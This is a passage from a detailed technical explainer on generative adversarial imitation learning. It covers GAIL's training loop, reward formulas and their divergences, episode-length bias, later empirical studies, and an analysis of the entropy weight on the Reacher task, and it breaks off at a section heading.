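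Restricting the policy to a neural network can break step 4, because the occupancy measures that a given network can produce need not form a convex set. The minimax theorem may then not apply, and a saddle point may not exist. Restricting the cost to a neural network has a similar effect on the search for a reward, because a point with zero gradient is no longer guaranteed to be a global optimum. That guarantee holds for rewards that are linear in their parameters, the case for which *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) proves the duality between likelihood and entropy.

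A limited discriminator also changes what the learner minimises. *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective* (2022) sets out an inequality, derived by earlier statisticians, in which the best score within a restricted set of classifiers is a lower bound on the true divergence. The discriminator can therefore fail completely to distinguish the learner from the expert even when the two differ, just as the cart with one feature could ignore the lanes.

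Yet the classifier needs some restriction when the recordings are finite and the states are continuous. An unrestricted classifier could give almost 0 to every recorded pair and almost 1 to everything else. It would then separate the expert from nearly any learner, so the divergence would be at its maximum for good and bad policies alike. The adversarial regulariser does not prevent this, because it limits the size of costs on the expert's data but not how sharply costs change between neighbouring states. In practice, smoothness has to come from the discriminator network's architecture and training.

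## Training the discriminator and the policy

GAIL trains a policy network with parameters $\theta$ and a discriminator network with parameters $w$. Both start with random values, and Ho and Ermon then repeat three steps:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record its trajectories.
2. Change $w$ slightly so that the discriminator separates these trajectories from the expert's a little better.
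3. Give every recorded state-action pair the cost $\log D_w(s,a)$, and change $\theta$ slightly so that the policy's expected total cost falls.

The second step is ordinary classifier training. It follows the gradient of the classifier's score from the derivation, estimated from the recorded data. The third step is reinforcement learning. In a generative adversarial network, derivatives pass from the discriminator straight back into the generator, but GAIL's policy affects its score partly through an environment with unknown dynamics. The policy therefore has to learn from sampled costs, using the gradient

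$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}_{\pi}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, Q(s,a)] - \lambda \nabla_\theta H(\pi_\theta)$$

Here the hat denotes an average over recorded data, and $Q(s,a)$ is the average discounted cost from the state-action pair $(s,a)$ onwards. Moving against the gradient makes an action less likely when high costs tend to follow it. The formula treats the discriminator as fixed, although the best discriminator changes with the policy. This causes no error if the discriminator is the best possible one for the current policy, because a small change in $D$ then leaves its score unchanged to first order.

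Gradients estimated from samples are noisy, so Ho and Ermon update the policy with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits how much each update can change the policy. The limit is on the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the old and new action probabilities, averaged over the states the policy visited.

### One training step by hand

Suppose there is one state and one choice to make. The expert picks action A 80% of the time and action B 20% of the time, and the learner picks each half the time. The best discriminator gives

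$$D(A) = \frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.8} = 0.385, \qquad D(B) = \frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.2} = 0.714$$

The costs are the logarithms of these numbers, −0.96 for A and −0.34 for B. A has the lower cost, so the learner starts picking it more often. If the cap on the divergence is 0.01, the update can raise the probability of A to at most about 57%. The best discriminator for this new policy gives 0.416 to A and 0.683 to B, and the difference in cost shrinks from 0.62 to 0.49. The updates continue until the learner picks A 80% of the time, when both values of $D$ are 1/2 and the two actions have the same cost.

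The example also shows why the policy should not fully minimise each cost. Under the first costs, the policy with the lowest expected cost picks A every time. The best discriminator would then have $D(B) = 0$, which makes B's cost minus infinity, and the next policy would pick B every time. The cost $\log D$ is reliable only for policies close to the one that produced the discriminator's data.

### The 2016 experiments

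Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid run. They trained the experts with TRPO on each task's true cost, and gave each imitation method recordings with about 50 state-action pairs per run. The baselines were behavioural cloning and two methods that used the linear cost classes of Abbeel and Ng and of Syed and Schapire.

The table gives average total reward on three of the harder tasks. HalfCheetah is a two-legged runner in a flat, two-dimensional world.

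| Task | Recorded runs | Cloning | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −494 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 3,719 | 4,840 | 4,463 |
| Ant | 4 | 1,612 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Ant | 25 | 3,236 | 4,133 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| Humanoid | 240 | 5,661 | 10,362 | 9,575 |

GAIL's advantage over cloning is largest when there are few recordings. The margins are wide but less conclusive than they look, partly because each score on these three tasks averages 50 runs of a single trained policy and so leaves out the variation between training runs. That variation can be large. On another task, which used a two-legged walker, cloning scored 5,947 with 11 recordings but only 1,264 with 18.

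The recordings were also deliberately sparse, with only one in every 20 steps kept. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) did the same in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* and noted that the purpose is to make imitation harder. They say behavioural cloning is competitive with GAIL when the trajectories are complete.

GAIL can learn from few demonstrations, but it still needs many steps in the environment. Ho and Ermon used 25 million steps for HalfCheetah and Ant and 75 million for the humanoid, which they described as comparable to what TRPO needed to train the experts from the true cost.

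### Reward formulas and their divergences

GAIL's reward is $-\log D$, but later researchers have tried other ways to turn the discriminator's output into a reward. It is easiest to compare them using the log ratio

$$\ell(s,a) = \log \frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_\pi(s,a)} = \log \frac{1 - D(s,a)}{D(s,a)}$$

where the second equality holds for the best discriminator. The log ratio is positive where the expert goes more often than the learner and negative where the learner goes more often. In the two-action example it is 0.47 for A and −0.92 for B.

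| Reward | In terms of $\ell$ | Divergence | Sign | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-\log D$ (GAIL) | $\log(1 + e^{\ell})$ | Jensen-Shannon | Positive | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| $\log(1 - D)$ | $-\log(1 + e^{-\ell})$ | No standard name | Negative | −0.49 | −1.25 |
| $\log(1 - D) - \log D$ (AIRL) | $\ell$ | Reverse Kullback-Leibler | Either | 0.47 | −0.92 |
| FAIRL | $-\ell e^{\ell}$ | Forward Kullback-Leibler | Either | −0.75 | 0.37 |

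The third reward comes from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a 2017 method for recovering a reusable reward. The average of $\ell$ over the learner's visits is $-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho_\pi \,\|\, \rho_E)$, so raising the average reward lowers this divergence. The divergence is large when the learner does things the expert never does. FAIRL, a variant from 2020, aims to minimize the forward divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho_E \,\|\, \rho_\pi)$, which is large when the learner fails to do things the expert does.

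FAIRL's rewards in the last row favour B, the action the learner already takes too often, so in this example a policy update moves the learner away from the expert. The average of $-\ell e^{\ell}$ over the learner's visits equals $-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho_E \,\|\, \rho_\pi)$ only if we recompute the reward whenever the policy changes, but a policy update holds the reward fixed. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* also derives a reward for the forward divergence that accounts for this, the ratio $\rho_E/\rho_\pi$. It gives 1.6 to A and 0.4 to B, so the learner moves towards the expert.

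### Episodes that end early or late

When all episodes have the same length, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which policy is best, so the sign of the rewards doesn't matter. The sign matters a lot when the learner's behaviour affects how long an episode lasts, because implementations commonly give zero reward for every step after the end. Rewards that are always positive, such as $-\log D$, then encourage the learner to prolong the episode, while rewards that are always negative, such as $\log(1 - D)$, encourage it to end the episode quickly.

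Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate this with two states and a goal. The expert moves from the first state to the second and then to the goal. A learner goes back from the second state to the first once before finishing. Under GAIL's formula, the best discriminator gives a reward of 0.69 for moving from the first state to the second, 1.10 for moving to the goal, and zero for going back, which the expert never does. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the expert's route earns a total of 1.78 and the loop earns 2.44, so even with the best discriminator, the learner earns more by looping than by copying the expert.

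The derivation of GAIL doesn't have this problem because its occupancy measures include the time after the task ends, as when the cart went on waiting at the dock, so they always have the same total. Kostrikov and colleagues restore the missing time by adding an absorbing state, which the agent enters when an episode ends and never leaves. They add it to both the expert's recordings and the learner's, so the discriminator learns a reward for it as it does for any other state. If we redo the example this way with discounted occupancies, the absorbing state has a reward of 0.70 per step, and the total reward is 70.0 for the expert's route and 69.0 for the loop.

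The bias can also make an imitation method look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the discriminator with a constant 1/2, so that every step earned the same positive reward whatever the agent did. Without using any demonstrations, this agent scored about 1,000 on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. That was roughly a third of the expert's score and more than cloning achieved. An episode on Hopper ends when the robot falls, so a fixed reward for each step already encourages the agent to stay upright. Walker, Ant and Humanoid have similar rules, but HalfCheetah episodes have a fixed length, so HalfCheetah provides the clearest evidence for GAIL among the 2016 results for simulated robots.

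The same bias hurts learning on tasks where the goal is to finish quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues had people use a virtual-reality headset to move a simulated robot arm to a block as fast as possible. With the reward $-\log D$ and no absorbing state, the learner failed completely despite 600 human demonstrations, but it learned quickly when the absorbing state was added.

### Faster training and its instability

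Discriminator-Actor-Critic also aimed to reduce the number of environment steps needed for training. TRPO uses each batch of trajectories once, then discards it. Kostrikov and colleagues kept every step in a replay buffer and reused old steps to train both networks, which cut the number of environment steps by a factor of about ten on average. As a result, the discriminator compares the expert with a mixture of all the policies so far instead of the current one. Weighting the old steps could correct for this, but the weights are hard to estimate, and they found that the method worked well without them. Without this correction, the method is less closely tied to the Jensen-Shannon objective than the original algorithm.

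Discriminator-Actor-Critic also uses a deterministic policy, which picks a single action in each state and adds random noise only for exploration. In *Exploring Gradient Explosion in Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) found that such policies often fail early in training. They ran three deterministic versions of GAIL 11 times on each of three simulated robots, and more than 36% of the runs never recovered from a bad start. The two stochastic versions always converged, but took about ten times as long.

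Wang and colleagues explain the failures by treating a deterministic policy as a bell curve of actions that becomes ever narrower. When the expert's action lies far outside the curve, the policy gradient grows without limit as the curve narrows, but stays bounded if the curve's width is fixed. Switching to AIRL's reward reduced the problem, as did clipping the reward (replacing very large values with a fixed maximum).

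### A test of fifty design choices

By 2021 researchers had proposed many changes to GAIL, mostly testing them one or two at a time. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, implemented more than 50 of these choices in one program and trained over 500,000 agents. They used ten tasks, each pairing an environment with a source of demonstrations. Five tasks used simulated walking or running robots. The other five used a simulated five-fingered hand that had to turn a pen, open a door or hammer a nail. The door and the hammer each had two sets of demonstrations, one from a person and one from a trained agent. All other demonstrations came from trained agents.

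Orsini and colleagues picked most settings at random, then measured how well the top 5% of agents did for each value of a given setting. This performance is roughly what a user could expect after trying 13 random configurations and keeping the best. The score averages performance over all of training, so it favours methods that learn fast. Sampling settings at random has an advantage over changing one at a time, because some settings interact strongly. For example, the best learning rate for the discriminator depends on how the discriminator is regularised.

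Orsini and colleagues' results for reward formulas fit the analysis of episode length. Without an absorbing state, $-\log D$ did much better than the others on tasks with variable length, where longer episodes usually meant better behaviour. Adding the absorbing state removed this advantage. AIRL's reward then did best on every task with demonstrations from a trained agent, and $\log(1 - D)$ was only slightly worse. FAIRL's reward did so badly in the first round that they dropped it from the main experiment. They suspect this was because its exponential term can produce very large values. Its tendency to move the policy the wrong way may be another reason.

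Some popular ideas made little difference. Ho and Ermon expected GAIL to learn much faster if it started from a cloned policy, but the gain was very small in most environments. The cloned policy quickly got worse at the start of training because the discriminator and the value estimates were still random. Clipping rewards helped $-\log D$ only a little, which suggests that the failures Wang and colleagues describe are less of a problem in well-tuned configurations. The choice of how to rescale observations before giving them to the networks often mattered more than the reward formula or the reinforcement learning algorithm.

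Regularisation makes it harder for the discriminator to memorise the recordings. Orsini and colleagues compared seven methods. A gradient penalty penalises the discriminator if its output changes too fast (or in some versions too slowly) between expert and learner data. Spectral normalisation limits the rate of change by rescaling each layer of the network. Both are common in adversarial training. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, and weight decay, which shrinks its parameters, come from ordinary supervised learning.

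Spectral normalisation did best overall, but the gradient penalty, dropout and weight decay were close behind. An earlier study had concluded that a gradient penalty was necessary when training reuses old data. Orsini and colleagues got excellent results on the same robots without any regulariser, provided the discriminator's learning rate was 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's. Regularisation helped on harder tasks such as Humanoid and the hand.

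### Human demonstrations

The best settings changed when the demonstrations came from a person. GAIL's $-\log D$ reward worked better than AIRL's, which had been best for demonstrations from trained agents. Stronger regularisation and smaller, slower-learning discriminators also helped more. It was even better to show the discriminator only states, whereas including actions improved results on most tasks when the expert was a trained agent.

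A plausible explanation from Orsini and colleagues is that the learner couldn't match the human recordings exactly. People sometimes pause to think, so they may repeatedly do nothing in the same state and then act. Their actions may also depend on more than the current state. In these recordings they decided when to stop, while the learner always had to act for 200 steps. AIRL's reward minimises the reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence, under which a single visit to a state the expert never visits carries an infinite penalty if the discriminator is perfect. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is bounded, so behaviour the learner cannot avoid has a limited effect.

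The evidence covers only two environments, and the human data in both is imperfect. The official reward for the door task is highest when the door is fully open, but the person sometimes stopped a little earlier, and some of the hammer recordings may be failed attempts. Still, the contrast is a serious problem for the benchmarks, because Ho and Ermon's experts were all trained agents, as were those in much of the later work. A method tuned on those benchmarks may be badly tuned for human demonstrations.

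### Searching for a better reward formula

Most reward formulas came from choosing a divergence and working out the reward that minimises it. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) instead searched for formulas that work well in training. The search started from the four formulas in the table above, written as short programs. In each round, the language model GPT-4.1-mini received pairs of formulas with their scores and combined them into new ones. Each new formula was then used to train a policy on a simplified version of the video game Space Invaders. Its score was the Wasserstein distance between the learner's behaviour and the expert's, which measures how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other.

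After 200 candidates and about three hours, the best formula was

$$r = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(\ell)\,\big(1 + \tanh \ell\big), \qquad \sigma(\ell) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\ell}}$$

For the best discriminator, this equals $(1-D)^3 / \big((1-D)^2 + D^2\big)$. In the two-action example, the reward is 0.44 for A and 0.04 for B. Compared with GAIL's reward, it reduced the Wasserstein distance by 20% and raised the score by 12.5% on the game used for the search.

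The new reward always lies between 0 and 1, and it falls almost to zero where the learner goes much more often than the expert. At $\ell = -2$, which the authors associate with nearly random behaviour, GAIL's reward is 18% of its value at $\ell = 0$, while the new reward is less than 1% of its value at $\ell = 0$. They argue that the reward GAIL still gives for poor behaviour makes the training signal noisier.

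The formula also did well on tasks not used in the search. With ten recordings per task, it reached 90% of expert performance on HalfCheetah and 88% on Ant, where cloning reached 9% and 23%. On Hopper it reached 1.72 times the expert's score. A learner with the expert's occupancy measure would score the same as the expert, so the Hopper result is poor imitation despite the high score.

The benefit of the new reward depends heavily on the discriminator. The next table gives average scores on three simplified video games, including the one used in the search, scaled so that random play scores 0 and the expert scores 1.

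| Regulariser | GAIL's reward | Discovered reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Weight decay | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Entropy bonus for the discriminator | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Spectral normalisation | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.73 | 0.85 |

The search used a gradient penalty throughout. The discovered reward wins in three of the five rows, but changing the regulariser for GAIL's reward makes a bigger difference than switching to the discovered reward under the usual gradient penalty. The discovered reward doesn't correspond to any f-divergence, so there is no proof that training with it leads to the expert's occupancy measure. It is also never negative, which makes it prone to the same episode-length bias as GAIL's. According to the paper, this bias is probably why AIRL's reward, which is often negative in practice, did badly on the games.

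### When cloning needs fewer demonstrations

All these experiments suggest that adversarial methods need fewer demonstrations than cloning, but recent theoretical results are more mixed. The strongest results for cloning are from Foster and colleagues in 2024. According to *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026), they showed that for a deterministic expert, cloning from $n$ recorded runs of $H$ steps loses at most about $H \log|\Pi| / n$ in total reward. Here $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner chooses between, which must include the expert's policy.

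This is compatible with the compounding errors that make cloning fail. A single wrong action may still ruin the rest of the run and lose up to $H$ in reward, but with enough recordings, the chance of taking any wrong action during a whole run is only about $\log|\Pi|/n$. Zhou and colleagues conclude from such results that one cannot claim imitation always requires interaction with the environment.

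Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, set these bounds beside their own for an adversarial method. Write $L_\pi$ for the logarithm of the number of candidate policies, $L_r$ for the corresponding measure of the candidate rewards, and $\sigma^2$ for the variance of the total reward. If the total reward lies between 0 and 1 and the learner should come within $\varepsilon$ of the expert, the number of recordings needed is, up to constants and logarithmic factors:

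| Expert | Environment | Cloning | Adversarial method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Deterministic | $L_\pi/\varepsilon$ | $L_r/\varepsilon$ |
| Deterministic | Random | $L_\pi/\varepsilon$ | $\sigma^2 L_r/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Stochastic | Either | $\sigma^2 L_\pi/\varepsilon^2$ | $\sigma^2 L_r/\varepsilon^2$ |

Adversarial matching has an advantage over cloning when the candidate rewards are much simpler than the candidate policies. In the extreme case, there is only one candidate reward, and the learner can use ordinary reinforcement learning without demonstrations. When a simple, deterministic expert acts in a very random environment, cloning has the advantage because it only has to learn the expert's action in each state. An adversarial method has to match how often the expert reaches each state, and in a small set of demonstrations those frequencies depend partly on chance.

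The accuracy required also affects which method needs fewer recordings. For the middle row with $L_\pi = 100$, $L_r = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.1$, the formulas give 1,000 recordings for cloning and 100 for the adversarial method at an error of 0.1. At an error of 0.001, they give 100,000 for cloning and 1,000,000 for the adversarial method. These figures are upper bounds with the constants left out, so they show how the comparison changes rather than how many recordings to collect.

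The favourable results for cloning may not carry over to robots. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* cites work from 2025 showing that copying a deterministic expert is hard when actions are continuous, even if the environment is deterministic, and that the usual training losses for cloning are not enough. Li and colleagues found that cloning fell far short of the expert in practice. With 64 recorded runs of the humanoid, cloning scored 343 and GAIL 1,614, against 5,885 for the expert. Their own method, which also learns a model of the environment, scored 5,816. GAIL reached only 27% of the expert's score, far below its 2016 result on a similar task, so its performance clearly varies with the implementation and the set-up.

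Both columns of the table concern matching the expert's reward, which can be far easier than matching its behaviour. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) gives an extreme case in which every question has two possible answers, both correct. A learner that knows this earns full reward without any demonstrations. But suppose the demonstrator always gives the same arbitrarily chosen answer to each question, and the learner sees $m$ examples drawn from $2m$ equally likely questions. However large $m$ is, at least half of the questions never come up, so the learner cannot find out which answers the demonstrator gives to them.

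## Setting the causal-entropy weight: the Reacher task

GAIL's objective includes a weight $\lambda$ on the policy's causal entropy, but Ho and Ermon set it to zero on eight of their nine tasks. The exception was Reacher, in which a simulated robot arm has to touch a target. GAIL also performed worst relative to behavioural cloning on this task. The Reacher experiment is small, but it is the 2016 paper's only evidence on whether the entropy term helps in practice.

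### The arm and its target

Reacher's arm has two joints and moves in a plane. At each of 50 steps, the policy outputs a torque for each joint. In each episode, the target appears at a random point within 0.2 of the arm's base and stays there.

Ho and Ermon took the task from Gym, a library of test environments. The documentation for Gym's *Reacher* lists 11 numbers in each observation: the sines and cosines of the two joint angles, the two angular velocities, the target's two coordinates, and the three components of the vector between target and fingertip. The vector's third component is always zero because the arm is flat, and the current version, Gymnasium's *Reacher*, drops it. Since each observation includes the target's coordinates, hidden information can't explain why the learner fails.

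The reward at each step is minus the distance from fingertip to target, minus the sum of the squared torques. The arm is about 0.2 long and starts almost stretched out, so if it never moved, it would be about 0.23 from the target on average and score about −12 per episode. Torques chosen uniformly between −1 and 1 lower the score by a further 33 per episode, which accounts for most of the random policy's score of −43. Distance alone can never lower the score much below −20, so a very low score means that the arm is applying too much torque, not just missing the target.

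### Three weights compared

For each setting, Ho and Ermon trained seven policies from different random starting points and ran each for 50 episodes. Every GAIL run used 10 million steps in the environment. The table gives the mean score and standard deviation.

| Recorded runs | Cloning | GAIL, $\lambda = 0$ | GAIL, $\lambda = 0.001$ | GAIL, $\lambda = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −10.97 ± 7.07 | −67.23 ± 88.99 | −32.37 ± 39.81 | −46.72 ± 82.88 |
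| 11 | −6.23 ± 3.29 | −6.06 ± 5.36 | −6.61 ± 5.11 | −9.26 ± 21.88 |
| 18 | −4.76 ± 2.31 | −8.25 ± 21.99 | −5.66 ± 3.15 | −5.04 ± 2.22 |

The expert scored −4.09 ± 1.70 and random actions scored −43.21 ± 4.32.

With four recordings, raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.001 halved the average loss. Ho and Ermon call this a slight improvement and report that it was statistically significant across training runs (one-sided Wilcoxon rank-sum test, p = .05). The test ranks all the runs by score and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. If each group had seven runs, p = .05 means that the run with entropy scored better in about 38 of the 49 pairings, compared with the 24 or 25 expected by chance.

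That is weak evidence. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about .10, and so would a correction for having tried two positive weights. The ordering changes with 11 recordings, where zero is the best weight, and with 18, where 0.01 is best, but the paper reports no test for either. Most of these differences are small compared with the spreads, so they may be noise.

With four recordings, all three versions of GAIL scored much worse than an arm that never moves, and even cloning scored only slightly better. The standard deviation of 89 at $\lambda = 0$ means that some policies must have output torques far outside the range −1 to 1, and that the penalty must have counted them in full. If every torque had stayed in that range, no episode could have scored below about −120, and scores averaging −67 could not have had a standard deviation above about 60. A minority of very low-scoring episodes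 probably dominates the average.

Cloning beat every version of GAIL with 4 and 18 recordings, and almost matched the best version with 11. One reason may be that Reacher's recordings, unlike those of the other simulated robots, were not sparse. Ho and Ermon kept about 50 state-action pairs per run, and a Reacher episode has only 50 steps, so its recordings were evidently complete. Kostrikov and colleagues later described cloning as competitive with GAIL when recordings are complete. Short episodes also leave less time for a cloned policy's errors to build up.

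### Entropy as an extra reward

To see what $\lambda$ does during training, write the causal entropy as $H(\pi) = -\sum_{s,a} \rho_\pi(s,a) \log \pi(a \mid s)$. Changing the policy's parameters changes this sum in two ways, by altering how often the agent visits each pair and by altering the logarithms. The second effect cancels. In each state it equals minus the gradient of $\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)$, and that sum is always 1. Ho and Ermon's appendix therefore obtains

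$$\nabla_\theta H(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, Q_{\log}(s,a)\right]$$

$$Q_{\log}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} -\gamma^t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\right]$$

This is the ordinary policy gradient for a reward of $-\log \pi(a \mid s)$, held fixed during the update, so GAIL with entropy trains the policy on the reward $-\log D - \lambda \log \pi$ at each step. The bonus is larger for unlikely actions, and an action also gets credit for leading to states where the agent will act more randomly.

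Common reinforcement learning code adds a simpler bonus for the entropy of the action probabilities in the states the agent has just visited, ignoring how the current action affects later entropy. In the earlier example of three equally good routes, two of which share their first road, maximizing causal entropy gives the shared road a probability of 2/3 because it leads to another choice. The per-step bonus gives each first road a probability of 1/2.

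On Reacher the two versions may well coincide. Policies for continuous control usually draw each action from a Gaussian, and many implementations learn one standard deviation for each action dimension and use it in every state. With such a policy and Reacher's fixed-length episodes, no action can lead to more entropy later than any other.

The entropy bonus is tiny at the weights Ho and Ermon tried. The entropy of a two-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each direction is $\log(2\pi e) + 2\log\sigma$. Shrinking $\sigma$ from 1 to 0.1 lowers the entropy by $2 \log 10 \approx 4.6$ nats (units of entropy with natural logarithms). At $\lambda = 0.001$, this reduces the bonus by 0.0046 per step. Lowering the discriminator's output from 0.500 to 0.498 would offset this.

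Such a small weight also barely changes GAIL's optimal policy. In the earlier example of an expert who takes one of two actions 90% of the time, the optimal learner takes that action 89.96% of the time at $\lambda = 0.001$. If training always reached the optimum, the difference would be too small to notice. So if the gain on Reacher is real, the entropy term must have changed the course of training.

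The entropy bonus could matter when the discriminator's output $D$ is close to 1 for everything the learner does. If $D$ lies between 0.99 and 0.999, for example, GAIL's reward $-\log D$ varies only between 0.010 and 0.001, and an entropy difference of 0.0046 is no longer negligible. The trust-region method that updates the policy scales each step to the size its limit allows, however small the rewards are. With an almost uninformative discriminator, it would take full-sized steps in directions set largely by noise, and a weak but consistent bonus could influence those directions.

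### Did the policy stop exploring too early?

Ho and Ermon don't explain why Reacher benefits from entropy. The usual argument is that entropy keeps the policy trying different actions, so it doesn't settle on poor behaviour before finding something better. Lee, Choi and Oh make this argument for imitation in *Maximum Causal Tsallis Entropy Imitation Learning*. They also reran Reacher with 4 to 25 recordings and three random seeds, and cloning again beat GAIL. Their method did best at every number of recordings, which they credit to wider exploration.

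Early loss of exploration does not by itself explain the scores in the 2016 table well. At $\lambda = 0$, the learner with 11 recordings came close to the expert with the same arm and the same number of practice steps as the learner with four, so having only four recordings must be part of the explanation. The scores also count against the simplest version of the idea, in which the policy becomes nearly deterministic and the arm hardly moves, because such an arm would score about −12. The policy could still have settled early on a forceful but wrong action. Its entropy during training would help test this, but the paper gives only final scores.

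### Did the discriminator memorise the targets?

Four recordings contain only four target positions, while the learner is given about 1,000 new targets in each round of training. A discriminator could therefore identify most of the expert's data by checking whether the target is in one of those four positions. The learner does not control where the target appears, so a reward based on this check would teach it nothing about how to move the arm.

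Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, found this failure in a harder setting, where a simulated robot arm had to learn to lift a red block from camera images and 100 human demonstrations. GAIL performed satisfactorily until they added two irrelevant blocks. The discriminator then reached perfect accuracy by memorising the initial block positions in all 100 demonstrations. It also labelled new human demonstrations as the learner's work.

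They tested the explanation by starting the learner's training episodes from block positions taken from the demonstrations, so that the discriminator could no longer use those positions to tell the learner from the expert. Performance in ordinary episodes improved a lot. General-purpose regularisation was not enough, because the discriminator needs the block positions to give a useful reward. All their adversarial learners already trained on randomly distorted images, and spectral normalisation helped only slightly.

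To fix this, they penalised the discriminator whenever it could distinguish the expert's episodes from the learner's using the first ten frames, before either had done anything relevant. With the extra blocks present, the best score in the first 12 hours of training rose from about 30 to about 180, out of a possible 200.

Memorisation would explain several features of the Reacher results. It would do the most damage with the fewest recordings, and it cannot affect cloning, which has no discriminator. It might also explain why Reacher was unusual, since the simulated runners have no target that changes between episodes. But Żołna and colleagues' discriminator memorised 100 arrangements, so one might expect memorisation to cause trouble with 11 targets too, yet GAIL did well with 11. Images also contain far more to memorise than the 11 numbers in a Reacher observation.

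The same control would be easy to run on Reacher by training the learner only on the four recorded targets and then testing it on random ones. Deleting the target's coordinates from the discriminator's input would not work, because they can be recovered by adding the fingertip-to-target vector to the fingertip's position, which the joint angles give. The target also matters to the task, unlike the extra blocks. Even if memorisation is the cause, policy entropy would not fix it, but would only change how the learner behaves while its reward is uninformative.

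### Was training unstable?

Adversarial training can also oscillate, with the policy and the discriminator each overcorrecting for changes in the other. Luo, Pearce and colleagues (2024) studied this in *C-GAIL* using control theory, modelling the two as a continuous-time system. They found that once the learner matches the expert and $D = 1/2$ everywhere, the system stays there if $\lambda = 0$ but generally drifts away if $\lambda > 0$, because the entropy bonus still favours some actions over others.

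They conclude that GAIL cannot converge to the expert's policy, but the effect should be small in practice. Ho and Ermon mostly used $\lambda = 0$, and at 0.001 the drift should end very close to the expert. The result also can't explain Reacher, where the worst score came from $\lambda = 0$. That setting does have the expert's policy as its resting point, but this helps only if training reaches it.

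Entropy might help by damping the policy's motion near the resting point. In a simplified, one-step version of the same equations, $\lambda$ adds to the damping that the discriminator already provides. A weight of 0.001 adds only about 1% for an action the expert takes 10% of the time, but more than doubles the damping for an action the expert takes 1% of the time. It is unclear whether this carries over to full episodes and continuous torques.

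Luo and colleagues' own remedy is to subtract $\frac{k}{2}(D - \frac{1}{2})^2$ from the discriminator's objective, which pulls its output towards 1/2. They added this penalty to Discriminator-Actor-Critic, the variant of GAIL that reuses old data, and ran it on Reacher with four demonstrations and five random seeds. Without the penalty, the score kept spiking even after the learner had matched the expert. The spikes disappeared when they added it, and the final score improved from −10.56 ± 5.61 to −8.61 ± 1.46.

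So instability does occur on Reacher with four demonstrations, and one can reduce it without adjusting the policy's entropy. This is the most direct evidence for any of the explanations, but the unpenalised baseline was already far better than the −67 of 2016, so it did not reproduce the original failure. A penalty on confident outputs would also restrain a discriminator that had memorised the targets, so its success does not distinguish between the two explanations. They are compatible, since memorisation is one way for a discriminator to become too confident. On the evidence so far, scarce data acting through the discriminator seems to me the most likely cause, with lost exploration as a possible consequence.

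### Tsallis entropy

Lee and colleagues changed the kind of entropy as well as its weight. Their causal Tsallis entropy replaces the reward $-\log \pi(a \mid s)$ with $\frac{1}{2}(1 - \pi(a \mid s))$. The optimal policy is then a "sparsemax" instead of a softmax:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \max\left(\frac{Q(s,a)}{\lambda} - \tau(s),\ 0\right)$$

The threshold $\tau(s)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. With $\lambda = 1$ and two actions with values 2 and 1, a softmax gives probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, while the sparsemax gives 1 and 0. If the values are 1.4 and 1, the sparsemax gives 0.7 and 0.3. The sparsemax can therefore mix between actions of similar value and give zero probability to clearly worse ones, whereas a softmax always gives some probability to every action. This suits experts who never take some of the available actions.

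For continuous actions, Lee and colleagues use a policy that mixes several Gaussians. The Shannon entropy of such a mixture, which is defined with a logarithm, has no exact formula, so programs have to approximate it. The Tsallis entropy can be calculated exactly, and it rises as the centres of the Gaussians move apart. In a test with four goals around a central starting point, this property helped the learner reach all four, as the expert did. Mixture policies trained with Shannon entropy earned similar rewards but neglected some of the goals.

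Tsallis entropy also penalizes a shrinking policy much more strongly than Shannon entropy does once the spread is small. For the two-dimensional Gaussian, reducing the spread from 1 to 0.1 lowers Tsallis entropy by 3.9 units and Shannon entropy by 4.6 nats. Reducing it from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers Shannon entropy by another 4.6 nats but Tsallis entropy by 394 units. The same numerical weight can therefore have very different effects under the two definitions.

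The Reacher result of Lee and colleagues fits the idea that exploration matters, but their method differed from GAIL in both its entropy term and its policy, which was a mixture rather than a single Gaussian. Across their four simulated robots, the mixture policy with Shannon entropy was consistently one of the two best methods, so some of the improvement probably comes from the mixture.

### Choosing the weight today

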